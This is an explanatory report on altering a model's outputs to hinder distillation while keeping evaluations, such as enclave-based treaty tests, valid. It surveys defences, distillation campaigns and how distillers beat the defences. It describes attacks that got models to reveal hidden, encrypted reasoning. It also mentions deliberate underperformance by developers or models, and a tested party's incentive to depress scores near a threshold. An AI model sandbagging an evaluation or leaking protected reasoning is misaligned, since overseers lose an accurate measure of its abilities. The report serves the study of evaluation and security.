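# Perturbing a model's outputs to hinder distillation while keeping its evaluation valid

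## Why would anyone alter a model's outputs during an evaluation?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student can gain much of its teacher's ability for a fraction of what the teacher cost to build. Developers routinely distil their own models because smaller models are cheaper to run, but they object when a competitor does it to them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses permission to separate acceptable distillation from the adversarial kind. A company may distil its own model or one whose licence allows it, while adversarial distillation often involves collecting a model's outputs covertly and against its terms of use.

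Testing what a model can do requires giving it hard problems and examining its answers, and good answers to hard problems are also good training data for a student model. If the evaluator is a rival, or might pass the answers to one, the model's owner has a reason to alter them before handing them over. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which aim to keep the text useful to a reader while making it less useful for training a student. However, the evaluation is meant to produce an accurate score, and altered answers may not give one.

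In this report, the tested party is the model's owner, and the evaluating party is whoever sets the tests and receives the outputs or scores. A distiller is anyone who trains a student model on released outputs. The evaluating party may also be the distiller, which is the hard case.

### What a student learns from

The most common kind of distillation needs only text. The distiller sends prompts to the teacher, stores the replies, and fine-tunes the student (continues training an existing model) on the pairs. A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of one, at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. Fine-tuning on text adjusts the student so that each token in the teacher's reply becomes more probable at that point. In symbols, training lowers −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the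 student gave to the teacher's token x.

The other kind uses the teacher's probabilities directly. Suppose that at some point the teacher gives 0.6 to "so", 0.3 to "thus" and 0.1 to "but". The text shows only the one word that came up. The probabilities also show that "thus" was a reasonable choice and "but" a poor one. The distiller then trains the student to reduce the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one distribution lies from another:

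KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. A student that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would be 0.20 nats from the teacher, and training would push that distance towards zero.

A distiller does not need the probability of every token. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained a small model from the open Qwen3 family on a larger one, using only the teacher's 15 or so most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 151,936. The small model did no worse on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, than students trained on the full distribution. Nemotron Nano, a different model family, needed around 130 tokens. The paper compared short lists with full ones, so it doesn't show how much probabilities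 add to plain text. But it suggests that a tested party that releases only the top few probabilities has given away most of what this kind of distillation uses.

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before the final answer, and this reasoning trace is usually far longer than the answer. A student can learn from every token in the trace. It then learns how to break a problem down as well as what the answer is, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

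Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuned two small open models on the output of DeepSeek's R1, once on its final answers alone and once on its full traces with the answers. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, the Qwen student scored 43.7% after training on the traces. Training on the answers alone lowered its score from 28.3% to 21.6%. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the Llama student scored 59.6% after the traces and 44.0% after the answers. In programming, Llama solved 9.8% of one set of tasks after the traces, 9.6% after the answers and 13.1% with no extra training, while Qwen gained a little from the traces. The advantage of traces is therefore large in mathematics and science but inconsistent in code.

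Model owners guard reasoning traces in particular. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically obscure the full reasoning from their users. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a released trace as forfeited intellectual property, because it lets competitors copy expensive abilities cheaply. It adds that a student model often fails to inherit the teacher's safety behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

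### A test between parties who distrust each other

Such an owner might agree to a rival's test as part of an arms control treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Each might want to test the other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. Scher and Thiergart name three requirements for such a test: the evaluating party must know it is testing the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

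The developer wants to hide its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from the evaluator. The evaluator also wants to hide its questions from the developer, because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a developer that knew them could train its model to underperform on those tasks.

The usual proposal is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is hardware that runs code in isolation and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Each party can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check that the enclave is running the agreed program before sending it anything secret.

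Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a full procedure of this kind. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. One party starts an enclave, and both check its attestation.
2. The tested party uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluating party uploads its questions and any grading code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. A party may black out portions that hold trade secrets, provided the hidden portions call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
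4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the questions through the model, and the grader scores the answers.
5. The enclave releases the result to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

Suppose the test has 500 items and the model makes ten attempts at each, writing a reasoning trace of about 1,000 tokens every time. The enclave then holds 5,000 attempts and about five million tokens of reasoning. Five hundred items is realistic, since *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used 500 prompts per benchmark in a prototype enclave evaluation. A 1,000-token trace is fairly short. R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens in the data that Zhang and colleagues used, which would bring the total to more than 30 million.

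The technology works, with some gaps. Trask and colleagues used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and they relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation, which real adversaries would find hard to accept. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also noted that NVIDIA's H100 chips supported enclaves on only one processor at a time, which rules out the largest models. That limit is easing, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that also covers the links between processors.

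### What should come out?

The tested party would prefer to release only one number. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the audit code produces a single aggregate result, and the attestation ties that result to the exact model, code and data behind it. In the running example, the code takes in 5,000 attempts and outputs only "52%", which is useless to a distiller.

The evaluating party can also do little to check the grading. The attestation proves that the agreed grading code ran, but not that it graded well, and grading code can fail for mundane reasons. In the same prototype, the model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test, or 57.4% after excluding responses that the grader could not parse. These percentages imply that about one response in ten could not be parsed. Somebody reading those responses could tell whether the model was failing or just formatting its answers oddly.

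Grading can also wrongly pass a model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, built a system in which language models read whole evaluation transcripts and look for cheating. This includes successful solutions reached by an unintended route, which the original grading would have counted as passes. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends this kind of review especially for systems that work on a task for a long time. A transcript records one attempt, including the model's hidden reasoning, its visible text and any calls to outside tools, as in the cyber tests described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The reasoning is useful to evaluators because it can reveal capabilities and risks that the final output does not show, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes.

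So the evaluating party has good reasons to ask for the 5,000 transcripts, which contain five million tokens of a strong model's reasoning on hard problems. Even if its motives are honest, the same file would be equally useful to a distiller. The Gemini pilot shows how quickly evaluators come to ask for outputs. The framework of Trask and colleagues sends the evaluator aggregate metrics, yet in the pilot, staff at AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, decrypted the outputs and judged them. AVERI does not compete with Google, but a competing laboratory in its place would have been reading text it could use as training data.

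The parties could do more of the checking inside the enclave, where the grader would work on unaltered outputs, but an evaluator who distrusts the grader will still want to read some of the output. Altering the text is an attempt to let the evaluator do that.

### Two places to change the text

The clean output is what the unaltered model produces, and the released output is what the other side receives. The tested party can make the two differ at either of two moments, and which text the grader sees depends on the moment it chooses.

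It can alter the text while the model is writing it. Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling changes the next-token distribution at every step to favour words that are plausible for the model but likely to harm a student. The enclave then contains 5,000 altered transcripts and no clean ones. The evaluating party receives the same text that the grader scored, so it can grade that text again. The weakness is that the score now describes the altered model.

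Or the tested party can wait until the grader has finished. The model writes 5,000 clean transcripts, the grader scores them, and only then does a program rewrite the copies that leave the enclave. Libon and colleagues list several defences that rewrite traces after generation, and commercial providers already do something similar when they show users a summary of a model's reasoning. Here the score does describe the clean model. But the evaluating party is reading transcripts that nobody graded, and if one looks wrong, it cannot easily tell whether the grader or the rewriting is to blame. (If the rewriting happens before the grader sees the text, this advantage disappears and the score is again a score of altered output.)

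### What the score is a score of

The capability score estimates how often the clean model succeeds under good elicitation. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to draw out a model's best performance. If pᵢ is the probability that the clean model solves item i on one attempt, the score estimates the average of p₁ to p₅₀₀. With 2,600 successes in 5,000 attempts, the estimate is 52%. The score describes the clean model because its owner will go on to use that version. The perturbed version writes slightly worse text to hinder distillation, so the owner has no reason to deploy it.

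How much a distortion matters depends on what the result is used to decide. Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on this test, and a model's clean score is 52%. If alteration during sampling lowers that score by four percentage points, about the loss in the leading example of Savani and colleagues, the evaluating party sees 48% and the treaty does not require the safeguards. A model with a clean score of 80% could lose the same four points and would still need the safeguards.

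Chance also moves a score near the line. In this example the standard error is between 0.7 and 2.2 points, depending on how similar the ten attempts at each item are. Adding items shrinks that error but not the loss from alteration. Alteration that pulls a model away from its preferred words usually lowers its score. Under such a treaty, the tested party benefits from a lower score and also has a reason to want strong alteration. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by developers or by models themselves, among the reasons an evaluation can miss a model's highest capability. A tested party that asks to perturb its outputs is asking the evaluating party to accept the same effect near the threshold.

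## How much could a rival learn from one evaluation's transcripts?

Whether a tested party has good reason to alter its transcripts depends on how much data a student model needs and how easily a rival could get similar data elsewhere.

The 5,000 transcripts in the running example total five million tokens but cover only 500 different problems. A student model probably learns less from ten solutions to one problem than from one solution to each of ten problems, so the count of 5,000 somewhat overstates how much a rival could learn from the set.

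### How few examples can be enough

Two papers suggest that a student can learn a lot from a set this small. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Both groups reported large gains on competition mathematics. The running example has more transcripts than either group used, but fewer distinct problems.

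Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters that already knew a good deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues think the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. If they are right, a thousand traces would do little for a student model that lacked the knowledge. The traces might also do less for a rival laboratory today, since its models probably reason at length already. The rival would want to learn whatever the tested model does better than its own, and these two papers don't measure how many traces it would need for that.

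Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling by training a student on one reply to each of 5,231 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and Libon and colleagues used the same set-up. This is close to the number of transcripts in the running example, but covers about ten times as many distinct problems. The student, a Llama model with three billion parameters, is much smaller than any model a rival laboratory would care about.

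A distiller that has used up the transcripts can also keep training with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to problems with known solutions and each update makes the correct answers more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a capable distiller would do this. They trained models on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination did best.

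Their explanation uses pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every thousand attempts. A run of 100 attempts will include a success about 10% of the time. If distillation raises the rate to one in a hundred, the model still fails almost every attempt, but a run of 100 now includes a success about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce, and the distilled model supplies far more of them. In the experiments, distillation raised pass@k at high k more than reinforcement learning did, even though it raised accuracy less.

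So the transcripts only have to get the student to the point where reinforcement learning works well, which may take less data than making it good through distillation alone. But a rival that wrote the evaluation already has the questions and answers and can run reinforcement learning on them without any transcripts. The transcripts are then worth only the improvement that distillation adds over reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to measure that improvement only in models of up to three billion parameters, so its size for a frontier model is unknown.

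### What distillers have allegedly collected

American companies accuse their rivals of collecting far more than a few thousand traces. In February 2026 Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, by matching internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

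Anthropic made larger claims in September in a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for several of the others. The table compares the February and September figures with the 5,000 transcripts of the running example.

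| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period | Multiple of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported February 2026 | 30 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported February 2026 | 680 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported February 2026 | 2,600 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 30,200 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 4,600 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 2,420 |
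| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 | 680 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign collected nearly three million exchanges a day, or 5,000 in under three minutes.

Other accusers give less detail. OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Google published its own evidence in the same month, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. Even one billion tokens would be 200 times as many as in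 the running example. The agencies also advise American developers to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers.

In the advisory, the agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Either the period is wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

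China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It had denied an earlier accusation that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. Moonshot also denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA. American developers face similar complaints. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according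 to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The counts come from the accusers' own logs, and outsiders cannot check them. Even if they are accurate, they show how much the distillers took, which may be much more than they needed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some of its traffic to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than to collect reasoning for a student to copy. CNA reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed live customer conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. If so, the volume partly reflects how many customers they had. The campaigns also covered coding, tool use, computer vision and much else, whereas a treaty evaluation might test one ability.

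There is also little public evidence of what the distillers gained. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions against the companies involved, but they concede that how much capability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed". They point out that outside data can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and does not always improve the resulting model.

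One campaign was much closer in size to an evaluation. OpenAI said that in two days of July 2026 it saw 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". The campaign had only about three times as many requests as the running example has transcripts, which is 5,000. Whoever ran it apparently thought reasoning traces on that scale were worth a coordinated attack, and a rival could get the example's 5,000 without one if the evaluation released full transcripts.

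### Why evaluation transcripts may be unusually useful

A rival that writes the test chooses which skills the transcripts will cover. Libon and colleagues observe that good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, which limits an ordinary distiller even when calls to the model are cheap. An evaluator has to write good problems anyway, because the test would be useless without them. A rival acting as evaluator can aim all 500 problems at the one skill its own model lacks, and truthfully tell the tested party that it needs to measure that skill.

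The rival also holds the answer key, which lets it discard failed attempts. At the example's score of 52%, it would keep 2,600 transcripts. The number of problems these cover depends on how the successes are distributed. If the model always solves 260 of the problems and never solves the rest, the rival gets correct solutions only to those 260. If the model has a 52% chance on every problem, ten attempts will almost always include a success, so the rival gets a correct solution to nearly all 500. It also gets several correct solutions to most problems and can keep the clearest. An ordinary distiller asking open-ended questions often has no easy way to tell which replies are right.

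The subject of the test may matter even more. Treaty parties would probably want to measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and developers restrict public access to those. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model line, but switched to an older model because Fable's defences were harder to beat. An evaluation that measures the full extent of a model's hacking ability would have to get past such defences or have the developer switch them off. Its transcripts could therefore contain material that a distiller had failed to get through the public service.

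However, a student trained on transcripts from only 500 problems might improve at problems of the same kind and nothing else. The rival also gets access only once, whereas a campaign that lasts for months can adjust based on its early data. Having access only once may matter less than it seems, though. Javaheri and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's own researchers ran three cycles of distillation and reinforcement learning, in which the model improved by one cycle wrote better training data for the next. A rival could use the transcripts to start such a process and then continue without the teacher.

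### What the rival could get anyway

If the tested model is already sold to the public, a rival can send it the same 500 questions, ten times each, and store the replies. Companies try to prevent large-scale collection of this kind, but 5,000 requests are few enough to pass for ordinary use. However, the rival would usually get only summaries of the model's reasoning.

Distillers have also found ways to recover hidden reasoning. The companies' systems return it to customers in encrypted form so that customers can send it back with their next request. Tom's Hardware describes two attacks on this system. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved the encrypted blocks and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning in new sessions. Independent researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The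 researchers' attacks worked on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July and stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

The companies have since made extraction harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These figures are Anthropic's assessment of its own defences. Even a 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, 300 times as many as in the running example.

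For a model on public sale, the evaluation adds little to the number of replies a determined rival can collect. If it releases full reasoning, though, those replies could be of much higher quality, and that advantage grows as the companies close the other routes. A company being tested could remove most of the advantage by showing the evaluator the same summaries it shows its customers, but the evaluator would then lose the reasoning that helps it check the grading.

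An unreleased model has no public service to query, so the transcripts might be the only outputs a rival sees before launch. Distillers evidently value new models. Anthropic says that when it released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A treaty that requires testing before release would give the evaluating party full reasoning from a new model before anyone else could buy access to it. The tested party's case for altering the transcripts is strongest in that situation, especially if the test covers an ability that it never intends to sell.

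## How did prediction poisoning work on classifiers, and did it last?

Image classifiers, which companies offered as paid online services, were the first models whose outputs researchers altered to hinder copying. For each image, a classifier returns a probability for each possible class, such as 0.70 for "sparrow", 0.20 for "finch" and 0.10 for "wren". Researchers who study classifiers usually call unauthorised distillation "model stealing" or "model extraction".

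A classifier is much easier to copy when it returns its full probabilities instead of only the top class. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, copied a classifier of handwritten digits. A student trained on the full probabilities for 300 images agreed with the original 97% of the time, while one trained on only the top class for 19,200 images agreed 96% of the time.

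An owner could therefore publish only the top class, but some customers need the probabilities. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that acts only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the owner returns misleading probabilities but tries to keep the top class unchanged.

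### Keeping the answer and changing the probabilities

Lee and colleagues called their perturbation the reverse sigmoid:

ŷⱼ = α · ( yⱼ − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½ ) )

Here yⱼ is the clean probability of class j and ŷⱼ is the released one. The sigmoid function s turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The owner sets the size of the perturbation with β and its sharpness with γ, and α rescales the results so they add up to 1. The inner bracket is positive when yⱼ is above one half and negative when it is below, so the formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones.

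Suppose the owner of the bird classifier releases (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) instead of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). With γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives probabilities close to the released ones, about (0.41, 0.33, 0.27). "Sparrow" is still the top class, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

The perturbation does spoil calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If a clean probability of 0.70 for sparrow is well calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 images that receive it are sparrows. A customer who sees the perturbed probability of 0.40 would expect only 400. A car that acts only when the top probability is above 0.5 would never act on these images, although the top class is right about 70% of the time.

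The perturbation also worsens log-loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct class, averaged over the test. For a sparrow it rises from 0.36 to 0.92. Averaged over sparrows, finches and wrens at their true frequencies, it rises from 0.80 to 0.99, and the difference of 0.19 nats is the KL divergence between the clean and released probabilities. An evaluator would therefore still measure this classifier's accuracy correctly, but would underrate it on log-loss or calibration.

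The distortion was larger in Lee and colleagues' experiments, at 1.26 nats on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 3.27 nats on the handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 the owner's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, and a student trained on the released probabilities reached 36%. However, the altered classifier gave the same top class as the clean one on only 85% of images. The formula can change the top class when no class clearly dominates. Here the changes mostly cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another, which is how accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change.

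A distiller can respond by discarding the probabilities and training on the top class alone. When Lee and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the student agreed with the original 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a student trained on the altered probabilities. It needed 19,200 queries, four times as many as a distiller would need against an unprotected classifier. They acknowledged that this method works against any defence that preserves the top class. They aimed to leave the distiller with no better option than this slower one.

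### Turning the student in the wrong direction

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, thought this was too weak. They found that a distiller who saw only the top class often did almost as well as one who saw the full output. Seeing only the top class lowered the student's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 23.4 points on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. So they designed a perturbation to interfere with the student's training, and allowed it to change the top class.

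A student learns through many small changes to its parameters, and the gradient gives the direction of each change. For one image, the direction is

u = Gᵀy = Σₖ yₖ · ∇ log F(x)ₖ

where F(x)ₖ is the probability that the student gives to class k. Each term ∇ log F(x)ₖ is the direction that would make class k more probable, and the matrix G holds one such direction per class. The teacher's probabilities yₖ are the weights in the sum, so an owner who changes the weights turns the student's next step. Orekondy and colleagues chose the released probabilities ỹ to turn it as far as possible:

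maximise ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

subject to ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε

The released probabilities must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction. The objective is therefore 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite ways. The distance between the clean and released probabilities can be at most ε. Orekondy and colleagues mostly measured this distance as the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.60 in the bird example and can never exceed 2. An optional constraint keeps the top class unchanged.

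The owner cannot see the real student, so it computes G on a stand-in, called a proxy student. A network with fixed random weights worked best as the proxy. Orekondy and colleagues suspected that a model with a high loss gives a stronger signal.

To find ỹ, their method picks the class that would turn the gradient furthest if it held all the probability. It then shifts the clean probabilities toward that single-class distribution as far as ε allows. With ε = 0.60 in the bird example, if "wren" is the most harmful class, the owner releases about (0.47, 0.13, 0.40) and "sparrow" stays on top. If "finch" is the most harmful, the owner releases about (0.44, 0.50, 0.06), which puts "finch" on top and makes the released answer wrong.

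Orekondy and colleagues gave each distiller 50,000 queries. Against the strongest attack, the defence cut the student's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by less than one point. On bird photographs, it cut the student's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's by two points.

But the perturbation slowed learning more than it misdirected it. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Orekondy and colleagues computed the perturbation from the student's actual parameters, which a real owner would never have. With perturbation limits that kept the owner's accuracy within ten points of normal, it turned the gradient by 24.9 degrees on average. A step at that angle still moves about 91% of its length in the right direction. The average student step pointed away from the true gradient, and training made the student worse, only at the maximum limit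 of 2, where the released probabilities can be entirely wrong.

Training on only the top class was again the distiller's best response. Against the variant that keeps the top class, it let the student recover up to all of its undefended performance. Against the variant that can change the top class, the student was still nine points worse. The remaining protection therefore seems to have come from wrong answers, which the owner's honest customers would also receive.

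### Misleading only on unusual queries

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to give the wrong answers only to distillers. They observed that a distiller usually lacks the kind of images that the classifier was built for, and sends others instead, such as cat photographs to a classifier of dog breeds. The classifier tends to give no class a high probability on such images. Their defence uses the highest class probability, y_max, to choose between the real classifier f and a second model f̂ that they trained to give wrong answers:

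y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

They set ν to 1,000, which makes the formula behave almost like a switch. The sparrow image has a y_max of 0.70, so if the threshold τ is 0.6, α is practically 0 and the customer gets the clean probabilities. If τ is 0.8, α is practically 1 and the customer gets the wrong ones.

On a set of flower photographs, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense cut the student's accuracy to 14.3%, while prediction poisoning left it at 63.6% for about the same loss in the owner's accuracy. They also found that prediction poisoning could reduce the owner's accuracy to zero while students still reached about 50% on two datasets. They attributed this to the correlation between the poisoned and clean probabilities, which students could still learn from.

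An honest user who sends an unusual image can also trigger the switch, and Khaled and colleagues point out that such false positives lower the classifier's performance. This would be especially bad in an evaluation, because evaluators choose hard items on purpose and a model is often less confident on them. The defence would then replace real answers with wrong ones on the items meant to test the model's limits.

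### Making the perturbation cheap

Prediction poisoning is also slow. To fill in G, the owner must run one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) through the proxy student for every class. That is feasible for ten classes but not for a language model that chooses among 151,936 tokens, like the Qwen models mentioned earlier. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, removed most of this cost with a method they called gradient redirection. The owner picks a target direction z and pushes the student's gradient towards it:

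maximise ỹᵀ(Gz), subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

The product Gz gives each class a number that measures how much extra probability on that class would push the student towards z. Mazeika and colleagues proved that the owner's best option is to add ε/2 to the class with the highest number and take the same total from the classes with the lowest. If "wren" has the highest number, "finch" the lowest and ε is 0.60, "wren" gains 0.30. "Finch" loses all of its 0.20 and "sparrow" loses the remaining 0.10, so the owner releases (0.60, 0.00, 0.40). Mazeika and colleagues also showed how to compute Gz directly with roughly as much computation as three extra runs of the proxy student, however many classes there are.

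If the owner pushes each gradient away from its true direction, the pushes from different images can cancel out. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this by using the same z for every image, one that pushes all the student's parameters upward, so the pushes added up. They also trained the proxy student on the distiller's queries. Khaled and colleagues call this impractical because it assumes that the distiller sends its queries in one large batch. In an enclave evaluation, however, the questions do arrive together, and a program inside the enclave could train the proxy without showing them to the owner.

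Mazeika and colleagues tested a distiller who had images similar to CIFAR-10's. Without a defence, its student misclassified 9.0% of the test images. With defences that lowered the owner's accuracy by one percentage point, the student's error rose to 16.4% under gradient redirection, 12.6% under prediction poisoning and 10.4% under adaptive misinformation. These effects are much smaller than those in the earlier papers. A rival that writes an evaluation is in this distiller's position, since it chooses the questions and knows exactly what the test covers.

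The protection also depended on changing the probabilities a lot. When the average distance between clean and released probabilities was 0.1, the student's error under gradient redirection was 9.5%, only slightly above the 9.0% without a defence. At a distance of 0.5, close to that in the bird example, the error was 15.5%. Mazeika and colleagues warned against judging defences by the owner's accuracy alone, because an owner can destroy most of the information in the probabilities by flattening them all, without losing any accuracy.

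### How distillers got around it

The defences worked less well against distillers who expected to see only the top class. Wang and colleagues designed *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) for this case. Their method trains a student on the teacher's top classes, erases the part of each image that the student relies on most, and sends the image back to the teacher. If the teacher now gives a different class, that class was probably the runner-up for the original image, which is some of the information that the owner withheld.

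The method also makes its own probabilities by averaging the student's predictions on several copies of an image, each with random parts erased. It then trains the next student on these averages, which dampens the effect of any single wrong label from the owner.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against KnockoffNets, an ordinary attack, with 30,000 queries. The table gives accuracies. A higher threshold means a stronger perturbation.

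| Defence and threshold | Owner | KnockoffNets student | Black-Box Dissector student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |

Under stronger prediction poisoning, the owner lost 2.1 points and the Black-Box Dissector student lost only 1.2. Under the strongest adaptive misinformation, the owner lost 6.4 points and the student 6.1. An owner gains little from a defence that hurts its customers at least as much as the distiller. The attack's inventors reported these results on one dataset and did not test gradient redirection, which came later. Mazeika and colleagues tested gradient redirection against students trained only on the top predicted class. These students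 usually did worse than students trained on the full altered probabilities, but they held up better against the strongest perturbations.

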